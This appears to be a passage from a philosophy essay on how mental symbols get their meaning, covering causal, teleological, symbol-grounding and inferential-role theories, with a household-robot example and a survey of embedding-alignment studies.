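A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. The philosopher Dennis Stampe drew attention to problems like this in 1977. They suggest that a symbol might represent something because of what causes it rather than what it resembles.

Fodor's basic formula is that a symbol expresses a property because there is a law that things with that property activate the symbol, in circumstances still to be specified. The symbol COW, for example, means *cow* because cows activate it. The law is more like a geologist's rule than a law of physics. The rule that one layer of rock lies below another, for instance, holds only if nothing has disturbed the layers.

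This theory doesn't require anyone inside the head to interpret COW, or a definition of a cow. It also explains how people with very different beliefs can think about the same animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor accepted that someone's knowledge of how dogs look and bark helps connect her DOG symbol with dogs. But he thought this was only a fact about how the connection works, and that a quite different set of beliefs could connect them just as well. So two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful, as many of Marti and colleagues' participants did, and still have SEAL symbols with the same meaning.

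In *Concepts*, Fodor described acquiring a concept as becoming "locked" to a property, without testing hypotheses. But if experience merely triggers the concept DOORKNOB, rather than giving a child evidence for a hypothesis, it is not obvious why doorknobs should trigger it better than pickles. Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of the book, doubt that any account of learning could satisfy all the conditions Fodor set.

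### A horse on a dark night

Suppose a farmer sees a horse in her field on a dark night and mistakes it for a cow. The horse has activated her COW symbol. But if COW means whatever activates it, then it means *cow or horse on a dark night*, so her thought is true, and the same reasoning would make every other mistaken thought true as well.

Fodor called this the *disjunction problem* in 1984, because the unwanted meaning is a disjunction (an "or"). It arises because causation alone does not make some causes right and others wrong. Smoke means fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, so smoke cannot be false in the way a thought can.

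COW has other unwanted causes besides horses. The question "Which animal moos?" activates it, and a drug or a surgeon's electrode might too. Whenever a cow activates the symbol through the farmer's eyes, it does so by casting an image on her retina, so that image is also a cause. A causal theorist has to explain why COW doesn't mean any of these other causes.

Stampe suggested that only causes operating in normal conditions fix a symbol's meaning. The farmer does not mistake horses for cows in good light, so this excludes the horse, and probably the drug. It does not exclude the question or the image on the retina, since neither is abnormal. Fodor also asked why COW should still mean *cow* after dark. Only cows activate it in daylight, but both cows and horses activate it in the dark, so one could just as well say that its meaning changes at sunset. To reject that suggestion, we need a reason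 why what activates the symbol in daylight should determine what it means at night.

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a symbol's meaning is settled while the thinker is learning. A teacher shows a child cows in good light and corrects her until only cows activate her symbol COW. If something else activates it later, she has made an error. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning ends, and that a horse wandering past on a dark night during the lessons would also have activated COW. The child may therefore have learned to respond both to cows and to horses on dark nights. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach her about cows doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves unexplained how the teacher's own thoughts are about cows.

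### Fodor's answer: asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, is to ask which causes depend on which. For the farmer, it works like this:

1. Cows activate COW, and so do horses on dark nights.
2. Suppose cows stopped activating COW, even in daylight. Horses would stop too, because a horse activates it only when the farmer takes the horse for a cow.
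3. Now suppose that horses stopped activating COW, perhaps because the farmer bought a good torch. Cows would still activate it.
4. The horse link therefore depends on the cow link, and the cow link does not depend on the horse link. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*.
5. COW means the thing whose link the others depend on, which is a cow. The farmer was wrong about the horse.

The test also rules out the disjunction "cows or horses on dark nights" as the meaning of COW. If cows stopped activating COW, the disjunctive link would break too, but the torch would break the disjunctive link without affecting the link from cows. The question about mooing activates COW only because cows do, so it is not part of the meaning.

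Stated generally, a symbol S means X if:

- it is a law that Xs activate S;
- whenever anything else activates S, its doing so depends asymmetrically on that law;
- the dependence holds at a given time and is not just a matter of which link came first.

Fodor needed the last condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. The dogs learned to salivate at a bell only because food already made them salivate, but salivation does not mean *food*.

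One objection is that step 2 seems to assume what it should explain. A horse activates COW only when the farmer takes it for a cow, and taking something for a cow means applying to it a symbol that already means *cow*. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, and several other critics argue that Fodor's conditions either fail to guarantee the right meaning or rely on notions that themselves need a theory of meaning.

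Fodor could explain the mistake by saying that, in the dark, a horse and a cow produce much the same pattern on the farmer's retina, and the pattern activates COW. This explanation does not mention meaning, but it gives COW the wrong meaning. If all cows changed colour and shape overnight, they would stop activating COW, but the old pattern would still activate it. If the pattern stopped activating COW, cows would stop activating it too. The cow link therefore depends on the pattern link and not the reverse, so on Fodor's theory COW would mean the pattern.

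Cows activate COW through many different sights, sounds and smells. Fodor thought that such an open-ended assortment could not be what the symbol means. He may be right, but the patterns still fail the second condition, which requires their links to COW to depend on the link between cows and COW. Each pattern would go on activating COW even if cows changed completely. An electrode in the farmer's brain could also activate COW whether or not cows did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if nearly every brain event has some independent cause of this kind, few symbols will satisfy the second condition.

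Things that nobody can tell apart cause a different problem. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and there was a time when nobody could distinguish them. Anything that stopped one of them activating a symbol would have stopped the other, so neither link depended on the other asymmetrically. On Fodor's conditions, nobody could then have had a symbol that meant *jadeite*, even someone who had only ever seen jadeite. (The Twin Earth thought experiment, about a liquid that looks exactly like water, presses the same point.)

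In *A Theory of Reference*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher Hilary Putnam asks how we are supposed to judge what would happen if a link were broken. Soldiers activate SOLDIER, and so do people pretending to be soldiers. Fodor must deny that soldiers would stop activating SOLDIER if pretenders stopped. Pretenders might never activate it if people could infallibly spot impostors, but that possibility is very remote. It seems a much smaller change for "soldier" to have meant something else, and in that case real soldiers would not activate SOLDIER either. Fodor cannot rule this out by insisting that the meaning stays the same, because meaning is what he wants to explain.

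Putnam also imagines that someone coins "superbillionaire" for anyone worth at least a hundred billion dollars. The few superbillionaires keep their wealth secret and despise the word, so none of them causes anyone to use it, but it still refers to them. Fodor can reasonably reply that the word's mentalese counterpart could be a complex phrase containing symbols for money and numbers, and that his theory need only cover the simple symbols from which thinkers build phrases. Putnam's other example, "witch", is harder for Fodor to answer. There are no witches to activate WITCH, so Fodor would have to say that witches would activate it if they existed. Putnam doubts that this is coherent, and in any case it's hard to see how we could discover scientifically what beings with magical powers would cause.

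Even if these problems have solutions, a purely causal theory has an awkward consequence, which Fodor accepted. If being water and being H₂O are the same property, whatever is lawfully connected to one is connected to the other, so the symbols WATER and H₂O mean the same. Oedipus's symbols for Jocasta and for his mother also have the same content, yet he wanted to marry Jocasta and was horrified at the idea of marrying his mother. Fodor explained that the two symbols affected his behaviour differently because their forms differed. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, report his further claim that such cases are rare accidents, since people generally know the facts on which their success depends. The only explanation they can think of for this rarity is natural selection, which Fodor was reluctant to invoke. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who wrote a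 book with Fodor and described himself as a Fodorian for most of his career, rejected a purely causal account of meaning.

### Symbols with a job to do

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on temperature and, slightly, on air pressure, so the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. The thermometer measures temperature because that is what it is for, so when pressure pushes the mercury up, the reading is wrong.

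Several philosophers have tried to explain error in thought by appealing to functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes their view as holding that the contents of mental representations depend, at least in part, on functions. No designer gives a brain its function, so these philosophers look to natural selection or learning. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive, and a heart has that function even when it fails.

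Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed this idea differently. Dretske begins with what a brain state indicates. In his later work, a state that indicates food comes to control an animal's movements during learning because it indicates food, and so acquires the function of indicating it. Millikan begins with the parts of the animal that use the symbol. Roughly, a symbol means whatever must be present for those parts to do, in the usual way, what natural selection favoured them for doing. The symbol can be wrong most of the time, as long as it was right often enough to be useful. A rabbit's danger signal, for example, may be a false alarm nine times out of ten.

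The standard test case is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark things moving across its view. The frog shoots out its tongue at such things, including small black pellets, but it can starve among dead flies because they do not move. The brain state that triggers the tongue might mean *fly*, *food*, or *small, dark, moving thing*, and which of these it means determines when the frog is mistaken.

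| If the frog's state means | A passing fly | A passing edible beetle | A passing pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fly* | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| *food* | correct | correct | mistaken |
| *small, dark, moving thing* | correct | correct | correct |

*Fly* is the most natural description and the hardest to defend, because beetles nourish frogs just as well. Millikan chooses *food*, because the tongue and stomach, which use the signal, benefited the frog's ancestors only when the tongue caught food, and an object's being small and dark did not nourish them. Karen Neander prefers *small, dark, moving thing*, because biologists who want to explain how a frog catches prey need to know what its eyes and brain respond to, which is size, shade and movement. On her view, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

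Fodor thought selection could not settle the matter. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was food. The frogs that caught more of them had more offspring, and this is true however we describe what they caught. Millikan can reply that we should ask why catching them helped, and the answer favours *food*. But Neander can ask why these frogs caught more than others did, and the answer to that favours *small, dark, moving thing*. Both questions have true answers, so the history alone doesn't determine which one gives the content.

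In 1992, Paul Pietroski imagined a case that makes Millikan's choice harder to accept. Some simple creatures develop a liking for red, and each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. The liking spreads because it keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the state that sends them uphill seems to mean something like *no predators this way*, although they have never noticed a predator and would not recognise one. It seems much more natural to say that they saw something red.

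It might not matter much if there were no fact about which description is right for a frog, but it matters for people, because a biologist can think about flies without thinking about food, and a theory of her thoughts has to distinguish the two. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, this is the main objection to the whole approach, that functions are not definite enough to fix definite contents. Even if Millikan's view of frogs is right, it may not extend to people.

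Fodor also doubted that natural selection could shape the brain in enough detail to produce particular symbols. It might favour larger brains, or regions devoted to vision, but it could hardly have given anyone a symbol for skyscrapers. This is a good objection to the idea that each symbol has its own history of selection. It is weaker against Dretske, who relies on learning, and Millikan, who thinks that an inherited ability to learn can give new functions to the states it produces. But anyone who relies on learning still has to explain why a child who would also have responded to a horse on a dark night was learning about cows.

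Philosophers disagree about how serious these problems are. In a blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Gualtiero Piccinini writes that three philosophers connected with Rutgers, where Fodor taught, told him it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had ever solved the disjunction problem. Piccinini was more optimistic. Frances Egan, replying to the post, did not recall any claim about accepted wisdom. Her narrower complaint, which the frog example supports, was that causal and function-based theories do not pick out contents as fine-grained as the ones we take mental representations to have.

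### Swampman

If a symbol's meaning depends on its history, something with no history has no meaningful symbols. Donald Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing beside it. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends by name, moves into his house and goes on writing philosophy.

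Nothing in Swampman's brain has a function, because neither evolution nor learning put it there. On a theory like Millikan's, he therefore has no beliefs when he first opens his eyes. Most people find this very hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who wanted a scientific account of meaning. Swampman was their most important reason for not adopting a function-based account. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* makes the case for him by adapting Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*, saying that he has eyes, hands and senses, eats the same food as we do, and laughs if you tickle him.

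Some defenders of function-based theories accept the conclusion and try to make it less strange. Neander points out that, if functions come from history, Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood either, even though it pumps. Biologists classify organs partly by descent, and few people have strong feelings about whether a heart made by lightning has a function. Millikan and David Papineau add that they are describing what thoughts are in the actual world, much as chemists discovered what water is. Imagining a watery liquid without hydrogen does not refute the chemists.

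The comparison with water only partly helps the function-based theorist. Chemists can use the composition of water to explain why it boils and freezes as it does. A function-based theorist wants to explain why Davidson walks to the fridge by his belief that there is beer in it. Swampman walks to the same fridge, by the same physical steps, apparently without the belief. Either the belief was not needed to explain what Davidson did, or Swampman has something that works just like it. Dretske argued that history explains why a brain state came to control a certain movement, even if the state's present physical properties explain how it does so. This gives Davidson's beliefs a role in explaining his behavior, but he and Swampman still seem very alike when they walk to the fridge.

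Swampman is no problem for Fodor, because asymmetric dependence concerns what would activate a symbol now. Cows would activate Swampman's COW, so it can mean *cow* from the start. But when Swampman greets a friend of Davidson's, he seems to remember someone he has never met, and Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise anybody. Perhaps we are intuitively readier to credit Swampman with the idea of a cow than with memories of a particular friend.

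### Sorting things, and the case of "justice"

Harnad's 1990 answer to the grounding problem (how a symbol's meaning could belong to the system itself) starts from what a thinker can do. He proposes that the mind first stores copies of the patterns that things produce on the senses. From many examples, it learns which features distinguish one category from others, perhaps with a neural network. The category's name is then a basic symbol, and the ability to pick out the category's members connects it to the world. Other symbols are combinations of these. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and she will recognise one when she sees it.

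Harnad's proposal is more definite than "the right kind of causal connection", and engineers can implement it. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor opposes the underlying idea, though not Harnad in particular. He denies that having a concept consists in being able to sort things or draw certain inferences. To have the concept DOG, he thinks, is to be able to think about dogs as dogs. A colour-blind person may not be able to sort red things from green ones, but it is not obvious that she cannot think about red.

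Fodor had a stronger argument about combinations. Someone can recognise typical pets, such as dogs, and typical fish, such as trout, without knowing what a typical pet fish looks like. The meaning of "pet fish" depends on the meanings of "pet" and "fish", but the ability to recognise a goldfish does not come from the abilities to recognise pets and fish. The zebra example works because stripes look much the same on a horse as anywhere else. Harnad could answer that "pet" is not a basic category, since nothing about a dog's appearance makes it a pet. That seems right, but it leaves fewer words that sorting can ground directly.

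"Justice" is a much harder test, because a fair verdict, an equal division of a cake and a decent wage have no shape, sound or smell in common. If JUSTICE is not basic, it must be a combination of basic symbols, but people have been trying to define justice since Plato without agreeing on what those components are. The likely ones, such as "deserve", "fair" and "right", are no easier to perceive than justice itself.

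In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues traced which words dictionaries use to define others, and found that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the rest, directly or through a chain of definitions. This is some evidence that a learner might need to ground only a small part of her vocabulary through the senses. However, some of that 1% has to come from a large, tightly connected core of defining words, which are less concrete than the words in the smaller groups around them. So the words she has to ground may include some for things that nobody can point to. Dictionary definitions are also often rough, and a reader who learned "justice" from one would still need considerable judgement to apply it.

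Alternatively, people might ground "justice" in situations and feelings. A child whose brother gets the bigger slice of cake knows what unfairness is like, even if she cannot define it, and she can sort later cases by whether they provoke the same protest. This is probably part of how children learn the word. But adults sort cases differently from one another. One person thinks an inheritance tax is just, and another thinks it is theft. If "justice" meant whatever each of them sorts under it, they would be talking about different things and would not be disagreeing. They plainly do disagree, so something other than their sorting must give them a common subject.

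Causal and function-based theories do not obviously do better. Reading about a just law can activate JUSTICE, but so can reading about an unjust one, and neither link seems to depend on the other in the way the horse link depends on the cow link. Natural selection may have favoured a sense of fairness because it helped people cooperate, but then the symbol might mean *whatever keeps the group together*, which is not the same as justice. The symbol for "and" is also difficult to explain, because there is no object like a cow for it to respond to.

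### The robot recognises the cat

Until now, the household robot has used its camera only to read letters. Suppose its designer trains it to recognise things, so that seeing Tib activates G17, seeing the doormat activates G18, and seeing one thing resting on another activates G19. The robot can then form the thought G19(G17, G18) by looking at the hall floor.

This helps with the swapped words. With "Tib" and "Mat" exchanged in its table, the robot sees the cat on the doormat and says "Mat is on Tib". It is much like the woman who watches Anna climb a tree and says that Beth is in it. If causal contact fixes meaning, the robot has confused two names, since G17 still responds to Tib. That seems right, and we could not have concluded it from the robot's table and rules alone.

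But a neighbour's grey tabby also visits, and at dusk it activates G17. On the simple causal theory, G17 means *Tib or the neighbour's cat at dusk*, so the robot never mistakes one for the other. Fodor would point out that a brighter lamp would break the tabby's link to G17 and leave Tib's intact. That meets half of his requirement. The other half is that breaking Tib's link must also break the tabby's. But if the vet shaves Tib, she stops activating G17 while the tabby still activates it. If we instead erased grey stripes from the robot's memory, both links would break. Fodor's conditions do not specify which way to break Tib's link.

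The robot's links to words are also a problem for Fodor. Hearing "Tib" activates G17, and would still do so if the camera fell off, because the word has its own row in the table. Fodor's second condition therefore fails for a robot that works exactly as its designer intended. Fodor could exclude words from the list of causes, as Putnam does to keep his discussion simple, but he would need a reason that didn't rely on the difference between a word and what it means.

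On a function-based theory, the answer depends on how the robot acquired its links. If the designer set them up to detect Tib, their function comes from his intentions, and G17 has only a borrowed meaning. If instead the robot fills a food bowl whenever G17 is active, and strengthens whichever links led to an empty bowl afterwards, G17 has a function that nobody gave it directly. But the neighbour's cat empties bowls too. The links have lasted because they bring food to hungry cats, so *hungry cat* fits their history better than *Tib*. *Tib* would fit better if the bowl opened only for the microchip in Tib's neck. On this theory, G17 would mean nothing in a copy of the robot that lightning assembled in a swamp, even though the copy would behave identically on its first evening.

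Harnad would ask whether the robot can pick out Tib. In daylight it can, and it can also tell whether she is on the mat or beside it, so G17 and G19 both have some grounding. At dusk it groups the two cats together. Its ability alone does not determine whether it is sorting Tib from other cats and sometimes failing, or sorting cats with a certain look from the rest and always succeeding.

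## The view that a symbol's relations to other symbols fix its meaning

No object activates a symbol for "and" the way cats activate a symbol for cats, but people reason with it, and some philosophers think its meaning comes from that reasoning. In their view, a symbol gets its meaning from its *inferential role*, the pattern of inferences in which it takes part. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block, 1998) describes a broad version of this view that also counts the symbol's role in perception and decisions, and what it would have led to in other circumstances.

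### Three rules for "and"

Suppose a thinker has a symbol G30 that joins two mental sentences, and that she finds three inferences compelling without needing a reason for them:

- from P and Q, infer G30(P, Q)
- from G30(P, Q), infer P
- from G30(P, Q), infer Q

We can work out what G30 means if we assume that these inferences never lead from a truth to a falsehood. If P and Q are both true, the first rule makes G30(P, Q) true. If P is false, G30(P, Q) must be false, because otherwise the second rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. By the third rule, G30(P, Q) must also be false if Q is false. So G30(P, Q) is true when both parts are true and false otherwise, which is how "and" works. A thinker who inferred G30(P, Q) from P alone, but not P from G30(P, Q), would mean something more like "or".

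Not every set of rules gives a symbol a meaning. In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", whose rules let a thinker infer "P tonk Q" from P, and Q from "P tonk Q". A thinker could therefore infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "Tib is a cat" in two steps. When P is true and Q is false, the first rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no meaning fits both rules. Defenders of inferential role can reasonably reply that the rules have to fit together, as the rules for "and" do.

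The theory also fits words that people can learn only in groups. Block's example is Newton's mechanics, where nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" in terms that a beginner already knows. Students learn them together by solving problems. The theory can also explain how Oedipus's symbols for Jocasta and for his mother differed in meaning, even though both referred to the same woman. He drew very different conclusions from the two symbols, so they had different inferential roles.

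### Why CAT is harder

Someone who rejects one of the three rules has not understood "and". Rules like that are hard to find for CAT. If Tib is a cat, people infer that she is an animal, has whiskers and catches mice. But some cats have no whiskers, many never catch a mouse, and a child who makes neither inference can still think about cats. The inference to "animal" is the best candidate, but it holds equally well for dogs. If we add inferences until only cats fit, we have written a definition, and Fodor objected that hardly any word has a definition that everyone accepts.

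People also reason badly. A gambler who has seen five heads in a row may infer that tails is now likely. If all his inferences help to fix what LIKELY means for him, it may mean something that makes this inference correct. The example of the farmer and the horse raised the same problem for perception. Block mentions the suggestion that we idealise, as physicists do when they ignore friction in describing falling bodies. But physicists know what friction is, and we would likewise need to know which inferences to ignore.

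Fodor's more basic complaint was that inferences lead only from symbols to other symbols. He compared some versions of the theory to the claim that "Napoleon won at Waterloo" means a set of instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library. Someone who follows the instructions gets only more words, as Harnad's learner does with her Chinese dictionary.

Block describes two ways to answer this. The philosopher Gilbert Harman extended the role into the world, so that the role of CAT includes its links to cats. Others prefer a two-factor theory, in which meaning consists of an inferential role inside the head and a reference determined by something else, perhaps a causal link. For example, if two people say "I am ill", both follow the same inner rule, that "I" stands for whoever is speaking, but they refer to different people.

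Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, contrast theories of this kind with those that rely on links to the world. Elsewhere they ask what makes a sentence's inferential role match its truth conditions, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is greenish" and yet be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block fairly answers that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces that question. But both of his answers to Fodor's complaint give up the idea that relations among symbols are enough to fix meaning, and whatever connects CAT to cats must still exclude horses mistaken for cats on dark nights.

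### Rapaport and meanings inside the head

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, agrees that symbols lead only to more symbols and thinks that this is enough. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, calls his theory *syntactic semantics*. Syntax usually covers the relations of symbols to one another, while semantics covers their relations to what they mean. He turns semantics into syntax like this:

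1. A thinker has an internal symbol for a word, such as "Tib".
2. She also has an internal representation of what the word is about, such as the one that forms when she sees the cat. In a brain, both of these consist of firing neurons.
3. If we treat the two as parts of one system, the relation between the word and its meaning is a relation between two items in that system.
4. A mechanism that works on form alone can handle such relations.

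Rapaport therefore rejects Searle's premise that handling symbols by their form can never be enough for meaning. One objection is that each set of symbols needs another set to explain it. Rapaport replies that a thinker can understand some symbols just by knowing how to work with them. For example, a pupil can solve 2x + 3 = 7 by following rules for moving terms around, without thinking of the equation as a pair of scales.

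Rapaport's best-known example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood. *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006) argues that she grew up in something like Searle's room and got out by learning that everything has a name, and that a computer could come to understand language in the same way. Her breakthrough came when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A causal theorist would say that the water itself mattered, while Rapaport would say that the feeling of water mattered, because it was one more item in her mind for the word to connect with.

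Jahren (1990) objected in *Can semantics be syntactic?* that an earlier version of the argument convinces only people who already assume that the right program is enough for a mind. The difficulty seems to be in step 2. When someone sees Tib, something forms in her head that is not a cat, and we can ask what makes it about Tib rather than the neighbour's tabby. Rapaport accepts that the answer might help explain how thoughts correspond to the world, but he thinks nobody needs it to explain or model thinking. He may be right, but he would then have explained how people use symbols without explaining what makes one of them about a cat.

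### Words as instructions

Noam Chomsky also uses "syntax" for everything inside the mind, including most of what linguists call semantics. He has a different aim from the inferential role theorists, because he doesn't think linguists need to explain how words refer. *Chomsky 1992 (part 3)*, a commentary that reproduces long passages of his work, includes his discussion of "house". If John paints his house brown, he paints the outside. If he cleans it, he may touch only the inside. Mary can be near the house when she is in the garden, but Peter is not near it when he is in the kitchen. Chomsky thinks much of this knowledge is inborn. He treats the step from painting a house brown to painting its outside as a relation between expressions, like rhyme.

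Chomsky uses the word "London" to argue that words do not refer to things. People can say that London is so unhappy, ugly and polluted that someone should destroy it and rebuild it 100 miles away, where it would still be London. Chomsky doubts that anything in the world is at once a population, a set of buildings and something that could survive the loss of both. He concludes that it is people who refer to things, using words to do so from one point of view or another. The commentator finds this conclusion less surprising than it sounds, because in ordinary English referring is something people intend to do, and words have no intentions.

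Paul Pietroski has developed a similar view, in which a word's meaning is an instruction to the mind. "Cow" is an instruction to fetch a concept, and "brown cow" is one to fetch two concepts and join them. "Book" can fetch the concept of a paper object or the concept of a text that exists in many copies. This fits well with Sperber and Wilson's claim that "open" gives a listener only a starting point.

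The argument about London is open to dispute, because a city might just be an unusual kind of thing, like an orchestra, which can replace all its players and move to another hall. But even if Chomsky is right about words, he has not answered the question about internal symbols. A mind that follows the instruction in "Tib" will fetch G17. That is enough for a linguist, but it does not explain why G17 is about a cat.

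### If every inference counts

Inferential role theorists still have to say which inferences fix a symbol's meaning. Fodor and Lepore set out an argument that, if any of them do, all of them do:

1. At least some of a symbol's inferences help to fix its meaning.
2. There is no principled line between those that do and those that don't.
3. So all of them do.

The second premise, from Quine, is that we cannot separate truths that hold because of meaning alone, such as "Bachelors are unmarried", from truths that also depend on how the world is, such as "Brown cows are dangerous". The conclusion is *holism*, the view that a symbol's meaning depends on its relations to all the others. If holism were true, no two people would share a concept, since no two people have quite the same beliefs. Nobody could change her mind about cats either, because her symbol CAT would change its meaning as soon as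 she learned anything new.

Fodor and Lepore don't accept this argument. They call it a slippery slope, as bad as arguing that everyone is tall because there is no exact line between tall and short. They think a better objection to inferential role theory concerns how meanings combine. A county might have 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with only ten brown cows among them. If those ten are fierce and everything else is harmless, a cow there has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and so does a brown thing, but a brown cow is certain to be. So a farmer who infers danger from "brown cow" is not relying on what she infers from "brown" or from "cow". But the meaning of "brown cow", like that of "pet fish", has to come from the meanings of its parts, so Fodor and Lepore conclude that meaning is not inferential role.

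Block offers two replies. A theorist can leave the inference to danger out of the meaning and keep only the basic rules that explain how someone uses a word in other cases. That works for "and", but nobody has produced a list of such rules for CAT. Choosing the inferences that hold because of meaning would also be circular, since the theory is supposed to explain meaning. Alternatively, a theorist can count every inference, so that the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is part of the meaning of both "brown" and "cow". Then the meaning of the phrase does depend on the meanings of its parts. But when the farmer learns that brown cows are dangerous, her word "brown" changes its meaning, even when she is talking about bread. Block also does not claim that this reply explains how people understand sentences.

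Rapaport accepts that no two people mean exactly the same thing. In his view, people almost never understand each other perfectly but almost always come close, and they can sort out any serious misunderstanding by asking, "By that, did you mean this?" He discusses an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her small child about electricity. The child has hardly any idea of what electricity is, but the two still communicate well enough, and it probably helps that both can see the socket.

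Many defenders say instead that people need only similar meanings, not identical ones. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, imagine that Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. It is natural to say that both have a concept of a mushroom and that John's is less well informed. Fodor replied to the appeal to similarity with a dilemma. Suppose two people's concepts of George Washington are similar because they share many beliefs about him. If they hold the same beliefs, some of their thoughts have identical contents after all. If their beliefs are only similar, we still have to explain what makes those beliefs similar.

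### Matching two conceptual systems

Goldstone and Rogosky tried to escape the dilemma with a computer program called ABSURDIST. It matches the concepts in one system to those in another without starting from shared beliefs, using only how similar the concepts within each system are to one another. If Joan's MUSHROOM is close to two of her concepts and far from a third, the program looks for a concept of John's that fits into his system in the same way. In simulations with simplified systems, these relations alone were enough to find matches. The program did better when it also had information from outside the systems, such as a label, and the two kinds of information strengthened each other. Goldstone and Rogosky concluded that a concept's relations to other concepts and its links to the world work together.

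In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) tested the idea on real data. They built one system from words that appear near each other in a huge collection of web pages, a second from things that appear together in photographs, and a third from sounds. Each concept in a system is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space where similar concepts are close together.

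An example with made-up numbers shows how they scored a match. Suppose the words are "cat", "dog" and "hammer", and we have three kinds of picture, X, Y and Z, but don't know what each kind shows.

| Words | Similarity in text | Pictures | Similarity in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.9 | X, Y | 0.8 |
| dog, hammer | 0.2 | Y, Z | 0.3 |
| cat, hammer | 0.1 | X, Z | 0.1 |

If we match "cat" with X, "dog" with Y and "hammer" with Z, the pairs of words have the same order of similarity as the corresponding pairs of X, Y and Z, so the rank correlation is 1. If we swap "cat" and "dog", the correlation falls to 0.5.

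Roads and Love scored up to 10,000 matchings at each level of accuracy, from completely wrong to completely right, and found that more accurate matchings tended to score higher. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 both for text and sound and for images and sound. It rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Confusing two things of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, while confusing two things of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%.

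With few concepts, a wrong matching often beat the right one. Roads and Love measured this on a scale from 0, where every wrong matching beats the right one, to 1, where none does. Ten concepts from text and images scored 0.50, and adding sound raised this to 0.61. With few concepts, words that children learn early also scored higher than randomly selected ones (0.65 against 0.53), which might help to explain how toddlers start learning words.

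This is good evidence that the structure exists, but weaker evidence that a learner could use it. Roads and Love already knew the correct matching and scored matchings against it. A child would have to find it, and even ten concepts can be matched in 3,628,800 ways. Most of their image data also came from labels that people had put on the photographs, so people who already had the concepts had helped to organise the pictures.

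Later researchers have found matches without knowing the answer in advance. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many of these studies. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched models of images with models of language without any paired examples. In a test with ten categories, where they could try every matching, they got up to 100% right. They also built a program that sorted pictures into ten categories without seeing a labelled one. It was right 51.1% of the time, while guessing would be right 10% of the time.

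Rishi Jha and colleagues developed a method called vec2vec, which translates one language model's embeddings of texts into another model's space. It works without paired examples, the original texts, or access to the model that produced the embeddings. According to Ramidi and Scharp, the translated embeddings scored up to about 0.92 for similarity to the correct ones, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. This is a close match, but both models had learned from human writing, so we should expect them to agree more than a model of text and a model of pictures would.

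A few known pairs also help match words to images. Kaarina Aho and colleagues gave a program some words already linked to images, then had it match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80% of the time when given 21 links and about 90% when given 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results largely answer the objection that similarity makes no sense without shared beliefs. Joan's MUSHROOM can correspond to John's because it has a similar place among her concepts, and we can measure this without deciding what either of them is thinking about. But for the same reason, we can't conclude from the measurement that they are thinking about mushrooms.

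### One pattern, many subjects

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know the physical world only through its structure, the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied the following year that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because given enough things, some relation among them always has the right pattern.

To apply this to symbols, suppose a thinker has three symbols, A, B and C, and one relation symbol, R, and her only thoughts are R(A, B) and R(B, C). Both thoughts are true if A stands for Tib, B for the doormat, C for the floor and R for the relation of resting on. They are also true if A stands for Jupiter, B for a teaspoon, C for Queen Victoria and R for the relation that holds only between Jupiter and the teaspoon and between the teaspoon and Queen Victoria. Mathematicians count any set of ordered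 pairs as a relation, so R can stand for this one. Adding symbols would not rule out such interpretations, because we can always list more pairs. If the pattern alone gave her symbols meaning, she would be thinking about Jupiter as much as about Tib.

The objection does not affect "and", but it does affect CAT and all the other symbols that are supposed to be about something.

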